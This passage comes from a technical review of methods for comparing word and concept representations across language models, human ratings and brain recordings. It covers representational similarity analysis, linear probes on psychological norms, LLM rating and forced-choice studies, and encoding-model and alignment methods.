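The brain data are the weakest part of the comparison. Participants read or heard whole sentences, so researchers had to decide which part of the recording belonged to each word. For fMRI, they used the signal from about four seconds after the word and averaged it over the contexts in which the word occurred. Responses to neighbouring words overlap, so each word's pattern partly includes responses to the words around it. One fMRI table uses 1,000 randomly chosen voxels, and the other has data from only six brain regions. Hussain and colleagues call the method relatively crude and warn against drawing strong conclusions about other kinds of brain data. The low correlations may therefore be due more to the difficulty of measuring single words within sentences than to how the brain represents them.

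### Using probes to find the differences

A correlation between RDMs does not show which distinctions two tables share. Hussain and colleagues therefore used linear probes, which predict a known property of a word from its vector. The properties came from psychNorms, a collection of 292 norms that the team assembled from earlier databases and a search of 3,056 articles. They sorted the norms into 27 categories. Most of the norms are human ratings, such as valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how exciting it is) and dominance (how much control it suggests). Others include word frequency and how quickly people recognise a word.

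If *M* is a table of word vectors and *y* lists the words' ratings, the probe finds the weights *w* that minimise

|*y* − *Mw*|² + α|*w*|²

The first term measures the error in the predictions. The second discourages large weights, which helps to prevent the probe from fitting noise when the table has many columns. The researchers trained each probe on four-fifths of the words, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every word had been in a test set. The score is

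*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *ŷ* is the predicted rating and *ȳ* is the average rating. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for every word scores 0. In the earlier example, dog, cat, hammer and saw had ratings of 9, 8, 1 and 1 for how alive they are. Predictions of 7, 7, 3 and 3 give an *R*² of 0.77. Predictions of 5, 4, 5 and 6 give −0.29, because they are worse than guessing the average. For norms that are categories, such as part of speech, the researchers used a classifier and a comparable score.

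The median *R*² was 0.38 for text, 0.22 for behaviour and −0.04 for brain data. Scores varied much more among the behaviour tables, where the middle half ran from 0.08 to 0.36, than among the text tables, where it ran from 0.36 to 0.41. The brain recordings are noisy, and some tables have nearly as many columns as words with ratings, which makes it hard to train a probe, so the negative score does not show that the brain lacks this information.

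The best text table beat the best behaviour table by 0.27 for the age at which people learn a word and by 0.19 for familiarity. The best behaviour table was ahead by 0.15 for dominance, 0.08 for arousal and 0.07 for valence. It was also ahead by 0.09 for motor norms, but this lead may be artificial because the Lancaster action ratings appear in both the motor norms and one of the behaviour tables, so a probe could predict these ratings from themselves.

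A second test avoided this problem and used the same words throughout. The researchers took the two best text tables and the best behaviour table, which came from word associations. They compared probes that combined text and associations against probes that combined the two text tables. A positive difference means that associations added more to text than a second text table did.

| Norm category | Difference in *R*² |
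|---|---|
| Dominance | +0.08 |
| Arousal | +0.07 |
| Valence | +0.05 |
| Emotion | +0.04 |
| Goals and needs | +0.04 |
| Motor | +0.03 |
| Social and moral | +0.03 |
| Frequency, familiarity and age of acquisition | −0.04 |
| Semantic diversity (how varied a word's contexts are) | −0.04 |
| Recognising written words | −0.06 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, and they are better evidence than the RSA results that behaviour contains something the text vectors lack. If associations helped only because they came from a different source, we would expect them to help with word frequency too, but there they did worse than a second text table. But the gains are modest. Valence, dominance and social or moral norms were among the easiest to predict in general, so text vectors already contain much of this information.

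The probe results do not measure how much each property contributes to the RSA scores. A probe can give a large weight to a direction in which the vectors vary only slightly, even though that direction has little effect on the cosine between two words. Valence could therefore be easy to predict from a table and hardly affect its RDM.

### From static vectors to hidden states

One of Hussain's co-authors has since applied psychNorms to newer models. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used probes on every layer of ten models, including Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, to predict 58 of the norms for 9,966 words. They presented each word alone, in a question about its meaning, and in 50 ordinary sentences, averaging the hidden states across the sentences.

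The main score, selectivity, is the *R*² of the real probe minus that of a probe trained on shuffled ratings. Context raised the median selectivity by 0.112 and improved the results for every norm. The final layer was not the best for any combination of model and norm. Word frequency and similar properties were easiest to predict from earlier layers, and valence and concreteness from later ones. A comparison that used only the last layer would therefore underestimate how much of this information a model contains.

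These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because the shuffled probes had negative *R*² values, between −0.58 and −0.01, and subtracting them raises the scores. For example, a real *R*² of 0.30 and a shuffled *R*² of −0.20 give a selectivity of 0.50. Tikhomirova and Wulff also did not test whether adding word associations to hidden states would improve the predictions, so it is still unknown whether current models already contain the information that associations added to static vectors.

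*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared the two kinds of text representation more directly, using each to predict the fMRI responses of people looking at photographs of objects. Concept representations from the language model LLaMA3-70B explained considerably more of the variation across the visual system than fastText vectors did, and fastText added little of its own. This suggests that comparisons using static vectors underestimate how much text and brain data have in common. However, the study fitted a weighted sum to predict each voxel, so we cannot infer from it how much an RSA score would rise.

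### The same 180 concepts as sentences, pictures and word clouds

Several comparisons with language models use fMRI data that Pereira and colleagues published in 2018. The participants thought about one highlighted concept at a time, which avoids dividing the recording of a continuous text into words. The 180 concepts include "bird", "ability" and "willingly". Each appeared in sentences, next to pictures, and in the middle of word clouds of related words. A concept had up to six different presentations of each type, and each presentation lasted three seconds, with a two-second break between presentations.

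Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, looked for voxels that responded similarly to a concept however it appeared. Let *s*, *p* and *w* be the lists of a voxel's average responses to the 180 concepts as sentences, pictures and word clouds. The voxel's semantic consistency is

*C* = ⅓[*r*(*s*, *p*) + *r*(*s*, *w*) + *r*(*w*, *p*)]

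where *r* is the Pearson correlation. A voxel scores highly if, for example, it responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats. Across 17 people, the most consistent voxels clustered in three regions of the left hemisphere. One is in the upper temporal lobe, one in the lower frontal lobe and one on the underside of the temporal lobe, near areas that process images.

The researchers averaged the brain responses across presentations of each concept, then calculated the correlation distance between every pair of the 180 brain patterns and every pair of the 180 model patterns. They compared the two resulting RDMs, each with 16,110 distinct entries, using Spearman's correlation. They tested 15 models, some trained only on text and others on text and images, and reported the best layer of each. For the baseline, they shuffled the concepts in the brain data and again chose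 the best layer, to account for this selection.

All 15 models scored significantly above this baseline in all three regions. Larger models in the same family did not score consistently higher, and additional training to follow instructions made no clear difference. The paper charts the RSA scores without giving their values and reports no noise ceiling. The results therefore show that the models and brain regions share some geometry, but not how close the models come to the best possible score.

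The researchers did estimate a noise ceiling when they used hidden states to predict voxel responses. Across 360 areas of the cortex, semantic consistency correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.79 for sentences, 0.74 for word clouds and 0.17 for pictures. After they divided the accuracy in each area by its noise ceiling, the correlations fell to 0.46, 0.63 and 0.02. Some areas had therefore seemed easier to predict partly because their signals were less noisy. Noise could also explain part of the differences between regions in the RSA scores.

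Adding the pictures raised the RSA scores of models that accept images, especially in the region on the underside of the temporal lobe. The pictures may give these models information that the region also represents. But the brain patterns in this comparison also included responses to pictures, so they averaged over more presentations and were probably less noisy. Less noise could raise the scores even if the models had learned nothing useful from the pictures, though it is less likely to explain why the gain was largest in a region close to visual areas.

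Given only text, models trained on images did about as well as the text-only models they were built on. In *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion from the same 180 concepts. They compared ten models with responses in the brain's language and visual networks in 16 people. Models trained on images and text tended to match the brain better than text-only ones, whether people saw pictures or read sentences. Older models that combine images and text in a shared encoder did better than newer ones that generate text.

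The two studies used different models, brain regions and dissimilarity formulas, so it is hard to say why they disagree. Bavaresco and colleagues also averaged all participants' RDMs before comparing them with the models, whereas Ryskina and colleagues scored each person separately. Bavaresco's team compared models using a standard formula for the difference between correlations. The formula treats the distances in an RDM as independent, so some of the differences between models may be less certain than they appear.

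The choice of concepts could also favour text-based models. Pereira and colleagues selected the concepts by clustering GloVe vectors, so the set covers the distinctions that these vectors capture. Text-based models might score lower on a set chosen by how things look or feel.

### Whole sentences and MEG

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compared 19 language models with fMRI from six people who read 243 sentences. Parra trained a linear model to predict each voxel's response and divided the resulting correlation by an estimated noise ceiling of 0.32. The best model, OPT-2.7B, scored 0.65, which implies a raw correlation of about 0.21. Comparing 0.65 with another study's unadjusted scores would greatly overstate the difference between them.

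Parra also tested three models with a similar design that had learned from proteins instead of language, and they did not match the brain. The network's design therefore does not produce the match by itself. The control is less informative about which aspect of language matters, because English sentences are meaningless input for a protein model. The protein models could have failed because they had not been exposed to English words, grammar or meaning.

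There is less evidence from MEG. Wang and colleagues report a match between trained MEG representations and text embeddings, but they give neither an RSA score nor a noise ceiling, so the size of the match is unknown.

### Image captions and visual cortex

A language model can also match brain activity in people who are not reading. In their 2026 study of image captions, Bavaresco and colleagues used fMRI from eight people who had each seen the same 906 photographs without captions. The researchers gave captions of the photographs to five language models trained only on text, and compared the resulting vectors with activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies or places.

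The researchers tested six sets of captions. Online workers wrote one set, which averaged 11 words per caption, and five image-reading models wrote the others, which averaged from 11 to 37 words. For each person and brain region, the researchers calculated RDMs from cosine distances and took the score of the best layer.

When the Qwen3 Embedding model processed the human-written captions, the estimated correlation was 0.20 for body regions, 0.12 for face regions and 0.14 for place regions. The longest captions, written by the model Molmo, raised the correlation to 0.24 for body regions and 0.17 for face regions. For place regions, most of the machine-written captions gave lower correlations than the human-written ones with Qwen3 Embedding.

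The estimates are slightly higher for place regions than for face regions, but once they are divided by the noise ceiling to account for noise, the captions explain face regions better. In every region, the captions explain less than half of the variation that a perfect model could explain. Vision models that receive the photographs do no better than the best captions, so the shortfall is not simply due to visual details missing from the captions.

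The best-matching layer also depended on the brain region. In Qwen3 Embedding, the match peaked at layer 24 for face and body regions and at layer 31 for place regions. In KaLM Embedding, it peaked at layers 24 to 34 for face and body regions and at layer 46 for place regions. The layers that best matched face and body regions matched place regions poorly. A single score for how brain-like a model is would hide this difference.

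The same eight people also arranged 100 of the photographs on a screen by similarity. The human-written captions, embedded with Qwen3 Embedding, had an estimated correlation of 0.21 with these judgments, and every other set of captions scored higher. The best combination came close to the lower bound of the noise ceiling. Some captions matched the judgments better than any of the vision models, including those trained on images with captions.

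The two best-performing language models, Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, had extra training to place texts with similar meanings close together. They outperformed models trained mainly to predict words on both brain activity and similarity judgments. This fits the idea that people arranged the photographs largely by their content, which a sentence can describe, and less by colours or layout, which most captions leave out.

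## Language models compared with human judgments and with their own behaviour

A language model can answer the same questionnaire as people, and the answers give one RDM for the model and one for the people. This comparison does not require choosing a layer, and it works even for models whose hidden states are not public. However, a separate test is needed to show whether a model's answers follow the geometry of its hidden states.

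### Rating words on 18 scales

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 English words on 18 scales, with instructions that matched those for human raters. Seven scales came from the Glasgow norms, for which 829 people had rated words on qualities such as valence, size and how easy something is to imagine. The other 11 were the Lancaster scales for six senses and five kinds of action. Each model gave every rating four times.

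The rows of these RDMs are words. For each group of scales, Xu and colleagues calculated the Euclidean distances between words and used Spearman's correlation to compare each model's RDM with each human rater's. The table shows the average for each company's two models.

| Scales | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | PaLM and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Glasgow scales | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Six senses | 0.39 | 0.08 |
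| Five kinds of action | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that language models match people less well on the senses than on the Glasgow scales, and least well on actions. But the OpenAI models did nearly as well on the senses as on the Glasgow scales, and the Google models did no worse on actions than on the senses.

All the scores are fairly low, partly because one person's ratings are noisy. The noise may also differ between the norms, because different people provided the ratings. According to *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, the Glasgow raters rated each word they saw on every scale, and each word had about 33 raters.

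To allow for disagreement between people, Xu and colleagues also compared model–human agreement with agreement between two people, one scale at a time. On all seven Glasgow scales, four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of action, they found no evidence that GPT-4 agreed with a person less than another person would. The other three models met this standard on some Glasgow scales but on none of the sensory or action scales. The gap was therefore much smaller for GPT-4 than for the other models. All four models are now several generations old.

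GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales that correlate with vision in the human ratings. This correlation explained 70% of the differences in improvement between scales, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Images may therefore have helped, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and the companies have published few details of their training. The overall pattern hardly changed after controlling for how concrete the words are.

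A poor rating does not necessarily mean that text lacks the relevant information. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which further training on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved models' performance.

### Choosing and rating objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task with the 1,854 THINGS objects to language models, some of which also accept images. They collected 4.7 million choices, about as many as the THINGS project collected from its human participants. They then fitted an embedding to the choices, with one row per object, as Hebart and colleagues had done for people.

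The model embeddings had 66 dimensions, the same number as the human embedding, and grouped objects in similar ways. Having the same number of dimensions does not mean that the dimensions correspond, and Du and colleagues describe the model and human representations as similar but not identical. The models that accept images matched people's choices more closely, according to the news agency Xinhua (2025).

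Researchers can also predict odd-one-out choices from a model's internal vectors. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) calculates the inner product for each pair of images in a triplet and treats the pair with the largest product as the most similar. The score is the proportion of human choices that the model reproduces. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, representations from language models scored below the limit of about 68% set by disagreement between people. The participants had seen photographs, whereas the representations came from text and diverged from people's judgments on visual dimensions.

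The choice of task can matter more for models than for people. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared feature lists, odd-one-out choices and similarity ratings. Distances based on a model's odd-one-out choices explained 82% of the variance in distances based on human feature lists, 80% for human odd-one-out choices and 69% for human similarity ratings. But when models rated pairs directly, at least one failed to separate living from nonliving things. The models were from the GPT-3 era, but the result is a reason not to treat results from one task as a full description of a model's concepts.

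Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had models rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. The models' ratings correlated modestly with people's for individual pairs, most of which had only one or two human ratings, and much more strongly when the researchers averaged the ratings within 30 types of rock.

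Sanders and colleagues also note that a model and a person can use the same dimensions but weight them differently, which lowers the correlation between their RDMs. They therefore converted GPT-4o's similarity ratings into positions in an eight-dimensional space and aligned that space with the human one. GPT-4o's positions correlated with people's at 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for red–green hue. When they used ten dimensions for the model's space before aligning it, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so the model's ratings contained information about hue that eight dimensions had not captured well.

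### When average ratings agree but distances do not

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared human and language model ratings of 240 sentences. The sentences included plain statements, idioms, emotional sentences, jokes, sarcasm and Gen Z slang. Half were altered versions without the relevant quality, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". The study reports data from 211 students, although it recruited 235 and excluded 14, which would leave 221. Each student rated about 32 sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. The models rated every sentence on every question.

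The researchers calculated two scores. The first averages the ratings within each type of sentence and correlates the 40 human averages with the 40 model averages. The second is an RSA score with sentences as rows, based on the Euclidean distances between their 40 ratings. Each model did the task with two prompts. One prompt closely followed the instructions given to the human participants, and the other also required a number from 1 to 10 and a one-sentence justification.

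| Model | Average ratings, prompt 1 | Distances, prompt 1 | Average ratings, prompt 2 | Distances, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Agreement on averages was usually higher than agreement on distances. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model takes two of these three idioms literally:

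| Sentence | People: positive, concerning, funny | Model: positive, concerning, funny |
|---|---|---|
| Break a leg today! | 9, 2, 4 | 1, 9, 2 |
| The homework is a piece of cake. | 8, 1, 3 | 8, 1, 3 |
| That's the last straw. | 1, 9, 2 | 9, 2, 4 |
| **Average** | **6, 4, 3** | **6, 4, 3** |

The averages are identical, so their correlation is 1. But the first two sentences are close together in people's ratings, while the last two are close together in the model's. The correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.48.

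A model can also match the distances between people's ratings when its averages don't correlate well with theirs. Suppose another model gives the same ratings as people, except that it rates each sentence five points funnier. Its averages are 6, 4 and 8, which correlate with the human averages at −0.33, but all the distances are the same as people's. A consistent difference like this could explain why Llama scored higher for distances than for averages with the first prompt. With the second prompt, its agreement on averages hardly changed, but its agreement on distances fell from 0.49 to 0.19. A small change in the instructions can therefore alter a model's measured geometry in a way that comparing averages would miss.

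It is unclear how close the models came to the best possible score, because the researchers reported two different ranges for the correlation between the distances from two groups of students, 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. With the first prompt, GPT-4 scored between about 0.50 and 0.85 on unaltered sentences, depending on the type of sentence. It therefore falls short of the higher range but may reach the lower one for some types.

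Bollepally and colleagues also tested two larger Gemma models and found no consistent benefit from size. The largest did well on sarcasm and slang, but the match for emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the series. The three models belong to different generations, so they differ in more than size.

### Distances between rating scales

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, used rating scales as the rows of the RDM. Twenty Mandarin speakers and five models (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) rated 766 nouns and verbs on ten scales: perception, motor content, space, time, socialness, animacy, emotion, attention, causality and drive. The RDM's 45 separate entries are the cosine distances between the lists of 766 ratings for each pair of scales. They show, for example, whether the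 words that score highly on emotion also score highly on socialness.

This RDM contains distances between scales, so it does not show which words are close together. If a model gave "dog" the ratings that people give "hammer", and "hammer" the ratings that people give "dog", the distances between scales would not change, because any two scales would still contain the same pairs of values in a different order. Many distances between words, however, would be wrong. The researchers also compared the ratings word by word on each scale. Nearly all the correlations with people were significant, so the models had not confused the words to this extent.

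Space was distinct from the other scales in the human RDM, whereas in the models' RDMs the distinct scale was animacy. The four newer models matched people better than GPT-3.5 did. The match improved with estimated model size, which explained about 16% of the variance across the 100 model-rater pairs. The companies have not published the sizes of the GPT models, so the ranking relies on outside estimates. The paper does not report the correlation for each model, so its results cannot be compared directly with the scores for words and sentences.

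Hong and colleagues then used the ratings to predict how the brain activity of 22 people listening to stories, measured with MEG, followed the storyteller's. The models' ratings predicted this as well as the human ratings did, but the ten scales contributed in different patterns, so equal accuracy did not mean that the models and people had the same geometry. Animacy differed most from the human pattern. The models' emotion ratings overlapped least with the human ratings in what they predicted, and larger models did no better on emotion.

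### What models share and what is specific to each

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, collected 74.9 million ratings from ten models to separate what the models have in common from what is specific to each. The models rated 107,083 words on 14 norms, five times each. The researchers divided each rating into five parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

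The word term captures what the models agree on, and the model term captures each model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The model × word term captures how a model differs from the others on a particular word, beyond that tendency. On average, the word term accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the model × word term for 16.9%. The model × word share ranged from 4.8% for valence to 34.0% for gender association.

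A general tendency to rate high or low does not affect Euclidean distances between words, as the example of five extra points for funniness showed, but the model × word term does, so it can give each model a partly distinct geometry. The models' average correlations with human norms were between 0.48 and 0.67. Kriegmair and Wulff suggest that models' representations are not just noisy versions of human ones.

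Because the shared component is large, a good prediction of a model's hidden states from its answers might only reflect what most models have in common. In that case, there would be little need to collect answers from that particular model.

### Comparing a model's choices with its hidden states

Schiekiera and colleagues tested how closely eight models' word choices matched their own hidden states. The 5,000 nouns used as cues form the rows. The models completed 17.5 million trials. In the 12.5 million forced-choice trials, they picked two words from each set of 16 candidates, which gave 626 responses per cue. In the 5.0 million free-association trials, they produced five words in each of 126 runs, which gave 630 responses per cue.

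The researchers weighted the counts with PPMI, calculated cosines between nouns, and correlated these with the cosines between hidden states for 500,000 noun pairs. They also tested similarities from three other sources: the consensus of the other seven models (their hidden-state similarities averaged over all layers), FastText's static vectors, and the hidden states of BERT, an older language model. The table gives the mean Pearson correlation across all eight models, their layers and four types of context.

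| Source of similarities | Correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Consensus of other models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Schiekiera and colleagues point out that forced choice reaches 58% of the consensus's correlation, but it explains only about a third as much variance (squared correlations of 0.18 and 0.55). The consensus has an advantage because it comes from hidden states for the same words in the same contexts, while forced choice uses only the words a model wrote.

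### Why forced choice gives a denser table

Each of the other 4,999 nouns appears with a cue exactly once, so a model can choose it at most once for that cue. After the researchers removed invalid answers, about 610 choices per cue remained, which fill 12% of a row with 5,000 columns. In free association, the models gave about 623 valid responses per cue, but these contained only 22 different words on average. That table has around 18,600 columns, so only about 0.1% of its cells are filled.

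If the forced choices were random, two rows would still share about 74 columns (5,000 × 0.122²). Related nouns can share more and unrelated ones fewer, so similarity varies finely. In free association, two nouns may share no responses, and their similarity is then zero whether they are slightly related or unrelated.

Forced choice also reveals weak relations that free responses can miss. If none of the 16 candidates has much to do with dogs, the model must still pick two, so it may pick "fence" over "violin". Its 630 free responses to "dog" may include neither word.

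The nearest-neighbour results support this explanation. For each noun's five nearest neighbours, the overlap with hidden states was 0.20 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association, so the two tasks were about equally good at finding close relations. With 200 neighbours, the overlap for forced choice rose to 0.29 (chance is 0.04), whereas the overlap for free association was highest with five. Most pairs of nouns are only weakly related, so the RSA score depends heavily on distinctions among weakly related pairs, which free association misses. Compressing the free-association table with SVD also improved its match, but compression made little difference to forced choice, as we would expect if sparseness were the problem.

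Forced choice had a larger advantage over free association for abstract nouns. Its correlation with hidden states was 0.32 higher for nouns about thinking, but only 0.10 higher for foods. Forced choice also matched hidden states better for common nouns than for rarer ones, with correlations of 0.47 for the most frequent third and 0.37 for the least frequent.

Models' free associations also differ from people's. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built association networks for people and three models, using words related to personality, stereotypes and morality. The human and model networks shared fewer than half of their words. The human associations also predicted ratings of valence, arousal, dominance and concreteness better than any model's did. Models' free associations are therefore a poor substitute for human ones, as well as a weak guide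 to the models' own hidden states.

### How the context and layer affect the match

The match also depended on the text around each noun when the researchers recorded its hidden state.

| Context | Forced choice | Free association |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 50 web sentences | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Question about the word's meaning | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Instructions for free association | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instructions for forced choice | 0.46 | 0.20 |

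Forced-choice results matched the hidden states equally well with either task's instructions, so the match did not depend on using the same instructions in both measurements. The prompts that focus on a single word also raised the hidden states' correlation with FastText from 0.15 to 0.21 and with the consensus from 0.57 to about 0.80. These prompts seem to make the hidden states more similar to all the other sources, not just to the model's own behaviour.

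With the question and the two sets of instructions, the match with forced choice peaked on average about 30% of the way through the network, or roughly layer 10 in a 32-layer model. With the web sentences, it peaked at about 72%, or roughly layer 23. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixing of meanings and topics in the averaged states. A researcher who looked only at layer 10 could therefore find a good match with one context and a poor one with another, even though the model and its choices were the same.

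### How much forced choice adds to the consensus

A correlation of 0.43 does not show how much forced choice reveals about one particular model. To measure this, Schiekiera and colleagues predicted the hidden-state similarity of each pair of nouns from five others:

hidden-state similarity ≈ *b*₀ + *b*₁(FastText) + *b*₂(BERT) + *b*₃(consensus) + *b*₄(forced choice) + *b*₅(free association)

They estimated the weights using pairs from 80% of the nouns and tested the predictions on all 499,500 pairs among the remaining 20%. For this test they used raw response counts rather than PPMI weights, which depend on totals for the whole table and would have leaked information about the test nouns into the training data.

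FastText, BERT and the consensus together had a mean *R*² of 0.569. Adding forced choice raised it by 0.022, and adding free association raised it by 0.002. The model with all five predictors had an *R*² of 0.587, only 0.018 higher than the three-predictor model, which is less than the reported gain from forced choice alone.

Rounding cannot explain the difference. Adding free association to forced choice may have made the predictions for new nouns slightly worse. The appendix repeats the figures without explaining them, and its analysis without mean-centring has a discrepancy in the other direction. There, the full model improved *R*² by 0.010, from 0.493 to 0.503, although the reported gains were 0.004 for forced choice and about zero for free association. The researchers may have averaged the gains and the totals differently. In the main analysis, the gain was about 0.02 by either figure,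 or 4–5% of the variance the other predictors left unexplained.

This gain is an average, and it was much larger for some models. For Gemma-2-9B with the averaged web sentences, adding the behavioural similarities raised *R*² by 0.159. The consensus generally matched hidden states from these sentences less well, which left more variance for the model's own choices to explain.

Forced choices contain a lot of information about which model made them. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the model from a noun's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other nouns. It was correct 99.96% of the time for new nouns, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% for guessing. This is compatible with the small gain in the regression, because a model could have a distinctive way of choosing, such as favouring certain words or list positions, that has little to do with the geometry of its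 hidden states.

### Inferring the geometry of closed models

Forced choice requires only written answers, so Schiekiera and colleagues see it as a way to study models whose hidden states are unavailable. For the eight models they tested, the answers reveal part of the internal geometry. Researchers could also estimate a closed model's geometry from the consensus of open models, which requires no access to the closed model. In this study, the consensus gave a much better estimate than forced choice, which added little to it on average.

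The consensus might work less well for a closed model. All eight models in the study have between 7 and 14 billion parameters and use the same general design. A much larger model, or one with unusual training, could differ more from the open ones, which would make its own choices more useful. The study cannot show how often this happens.

The regression also used each model's own hidden states to estimate the weights, so it tested predictions for new words but not for new models. A researcher studying a closed model would have to use weights estimated from open models. To test whether this works, the researcher could estimate the weights from seven of the eight models and predict the hidden-state similarities of the eighth. The researcher would also have to decide which layer and context the estimate describes, since the match varied widely across layers and contexts.

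Schiekiera and colleagues studied only common English nouns, so the results may not apply to verbs, rare words or other languages. They note that the forced-choice geometry could also change with the number of candidates or how they are grouped. Their analysis is correlational, so it does not show that the hidden-state features behind the match cause the model's choices. To test this, they suggest changing or removing particular activations and checking whether the similarities in the model's choices shift as predicted.

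## Methods that learn a correspondence between units or items

An RSA score measures how well two geometries agree, but it does not provide a formula for converting one system's values into the other's. Suppose the raters from the four-word example also score "wolf" 9 for alive and 1 for graspable. Their RDM then places wolf close to dog, but RSA cannot predict the response in voxel 2 because it does not link that voxel to either scale. For the same reason, rotating a system can leave its RSA score unchanged even if no unit keeps its meaning.

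Other methods learn the missing correspondence between two systems' units or items. Encoding models predict one system's units from the other's, soft matching pairs individual units that respond similarly, and Gromov–Wasserstein alignment pairs items rather than units.

### Predicting one system's units from another's

An encoding model predicts each unit of one system from a weighted sum of the other system's units. For voxel 2 and the two ratings, the best-fitting formula is

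voxel 2 ≈ 4.81 − 0.48 × alive − 0.10 × graspable

which predicts about 0.4 for wolf. A researcher could then put the word in a scanning session and check the prediction. Four words are far too few to trust three fitted numbers, and the problem gets worse when a language model supplies thousands of coordinates. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which adds the same penalty on large weights as the linear probes described earlier. They fit the weights on some items and test the predictions on others.

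The result can depend on the direction of the prediction. Suppose system A has one unit for animals and one for heavy things, while system B has only a unit for animals:

| Item | A: animal | A: heavy | B: animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| hammer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| saw | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A predicts B perfectly. B predicts A's animal unit perfectly but carries no information about the heavy unit, so the average *R*² in that direction is 0.5. More data would not help, because B does not distinguish a dog from a cat. RSA gives the same score in both directions, here a Pearson correlation of 0.50 between the squared distances. Most studies predict the brain from the model, so a model can score well even if it makes many distinctions that the brain region does not.

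Flexible weights can also hide differences between models, because a large weight can amplify a faint distinction between items. The ridge penalty discourages large weights, but with enough clean data researchers can use a penalty small enough to allow them.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, looked for this problem in the fMRI responses of four people to 1,000 photographs. They compared three visual pathways with four networks trained to classify objects. Two were convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, and two were transformers, one of them a hybrid with convolutional layers. Ridge regression gave similar rankings for all the combinations. Under soft matching, a stricter score, the convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than the transformers did, and all four networks matched it better than they matched the other two pathways.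 Khosla and Williams point out that this fits the ventral stream's supposed role in recognising objects. This makes the result plausible but does not independently confirm that soft matching ranked the models correctly.

### Rotating brains and reweighting features

Hyperalignment links people's voxels with a much less flexible map, by applying Procrustes analysis to their response patterns. If *X* and *Y* are two people's centred tables, it finds the rotation or reflection *Q* that minimises the distance

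|*X* − *YQ*|

To align a whole group, researchers can start with one person's table, rotate the next person's to fit it, average the two, and continue. They then rotate everyone to the final average. Here is an example with two people and two voxels each:

| Item | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 2 after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |
| hammer | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) |

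If person 1's pattern for wolf is (2.5, 0.5), reversing the rotation predicts (−0.5, 2.5) for person 2. RSA would find the two geometries identical but could not make this prediction. The rotation leaves each person's Euclidean distances unchanged, so hyperalignment adds a link between voxels without changing the RDMs. A rotation can't stretch or discard a dimension, so it predicts well only if the two geometries are already similar.

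Feature-reweighted RSA is a middle course between fixed RSA and an encoding model. It still compares distances, but gives each of the model's features a fitted weight:

*d*² = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ)²

In the example with the heavy unit, setting that unit's weight to 0 makes A's distances identical to B's and raises the correlation from 0.50 to 1. This shows that A contains B's geometry, not that the two systems had the same geometry before the reweighting. Researchers have to test fitted weights on new items.

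Another version, voxel-encoding RSA, uses ridge regression to predict each voxel's response to the new items. It then compares the similarities between the predicted patterns with the similarities between the measured patterns.

### Regression and RSA as ways to choose a model

Researchers often need to know which of two models is better rather than how good each one is. Gao, Chen and colleagues, in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, tested regression and RSA on simulated data where they knew the right answer. In the standard simulation, they created 20 features for each of 200 items and used them to generate one response per item, comparable to a reaction time. They built a rival model by replacing five features with random values that had the same pattern of correlations. Each method then chose the model with the higher score. They repeated this 1,000 times.

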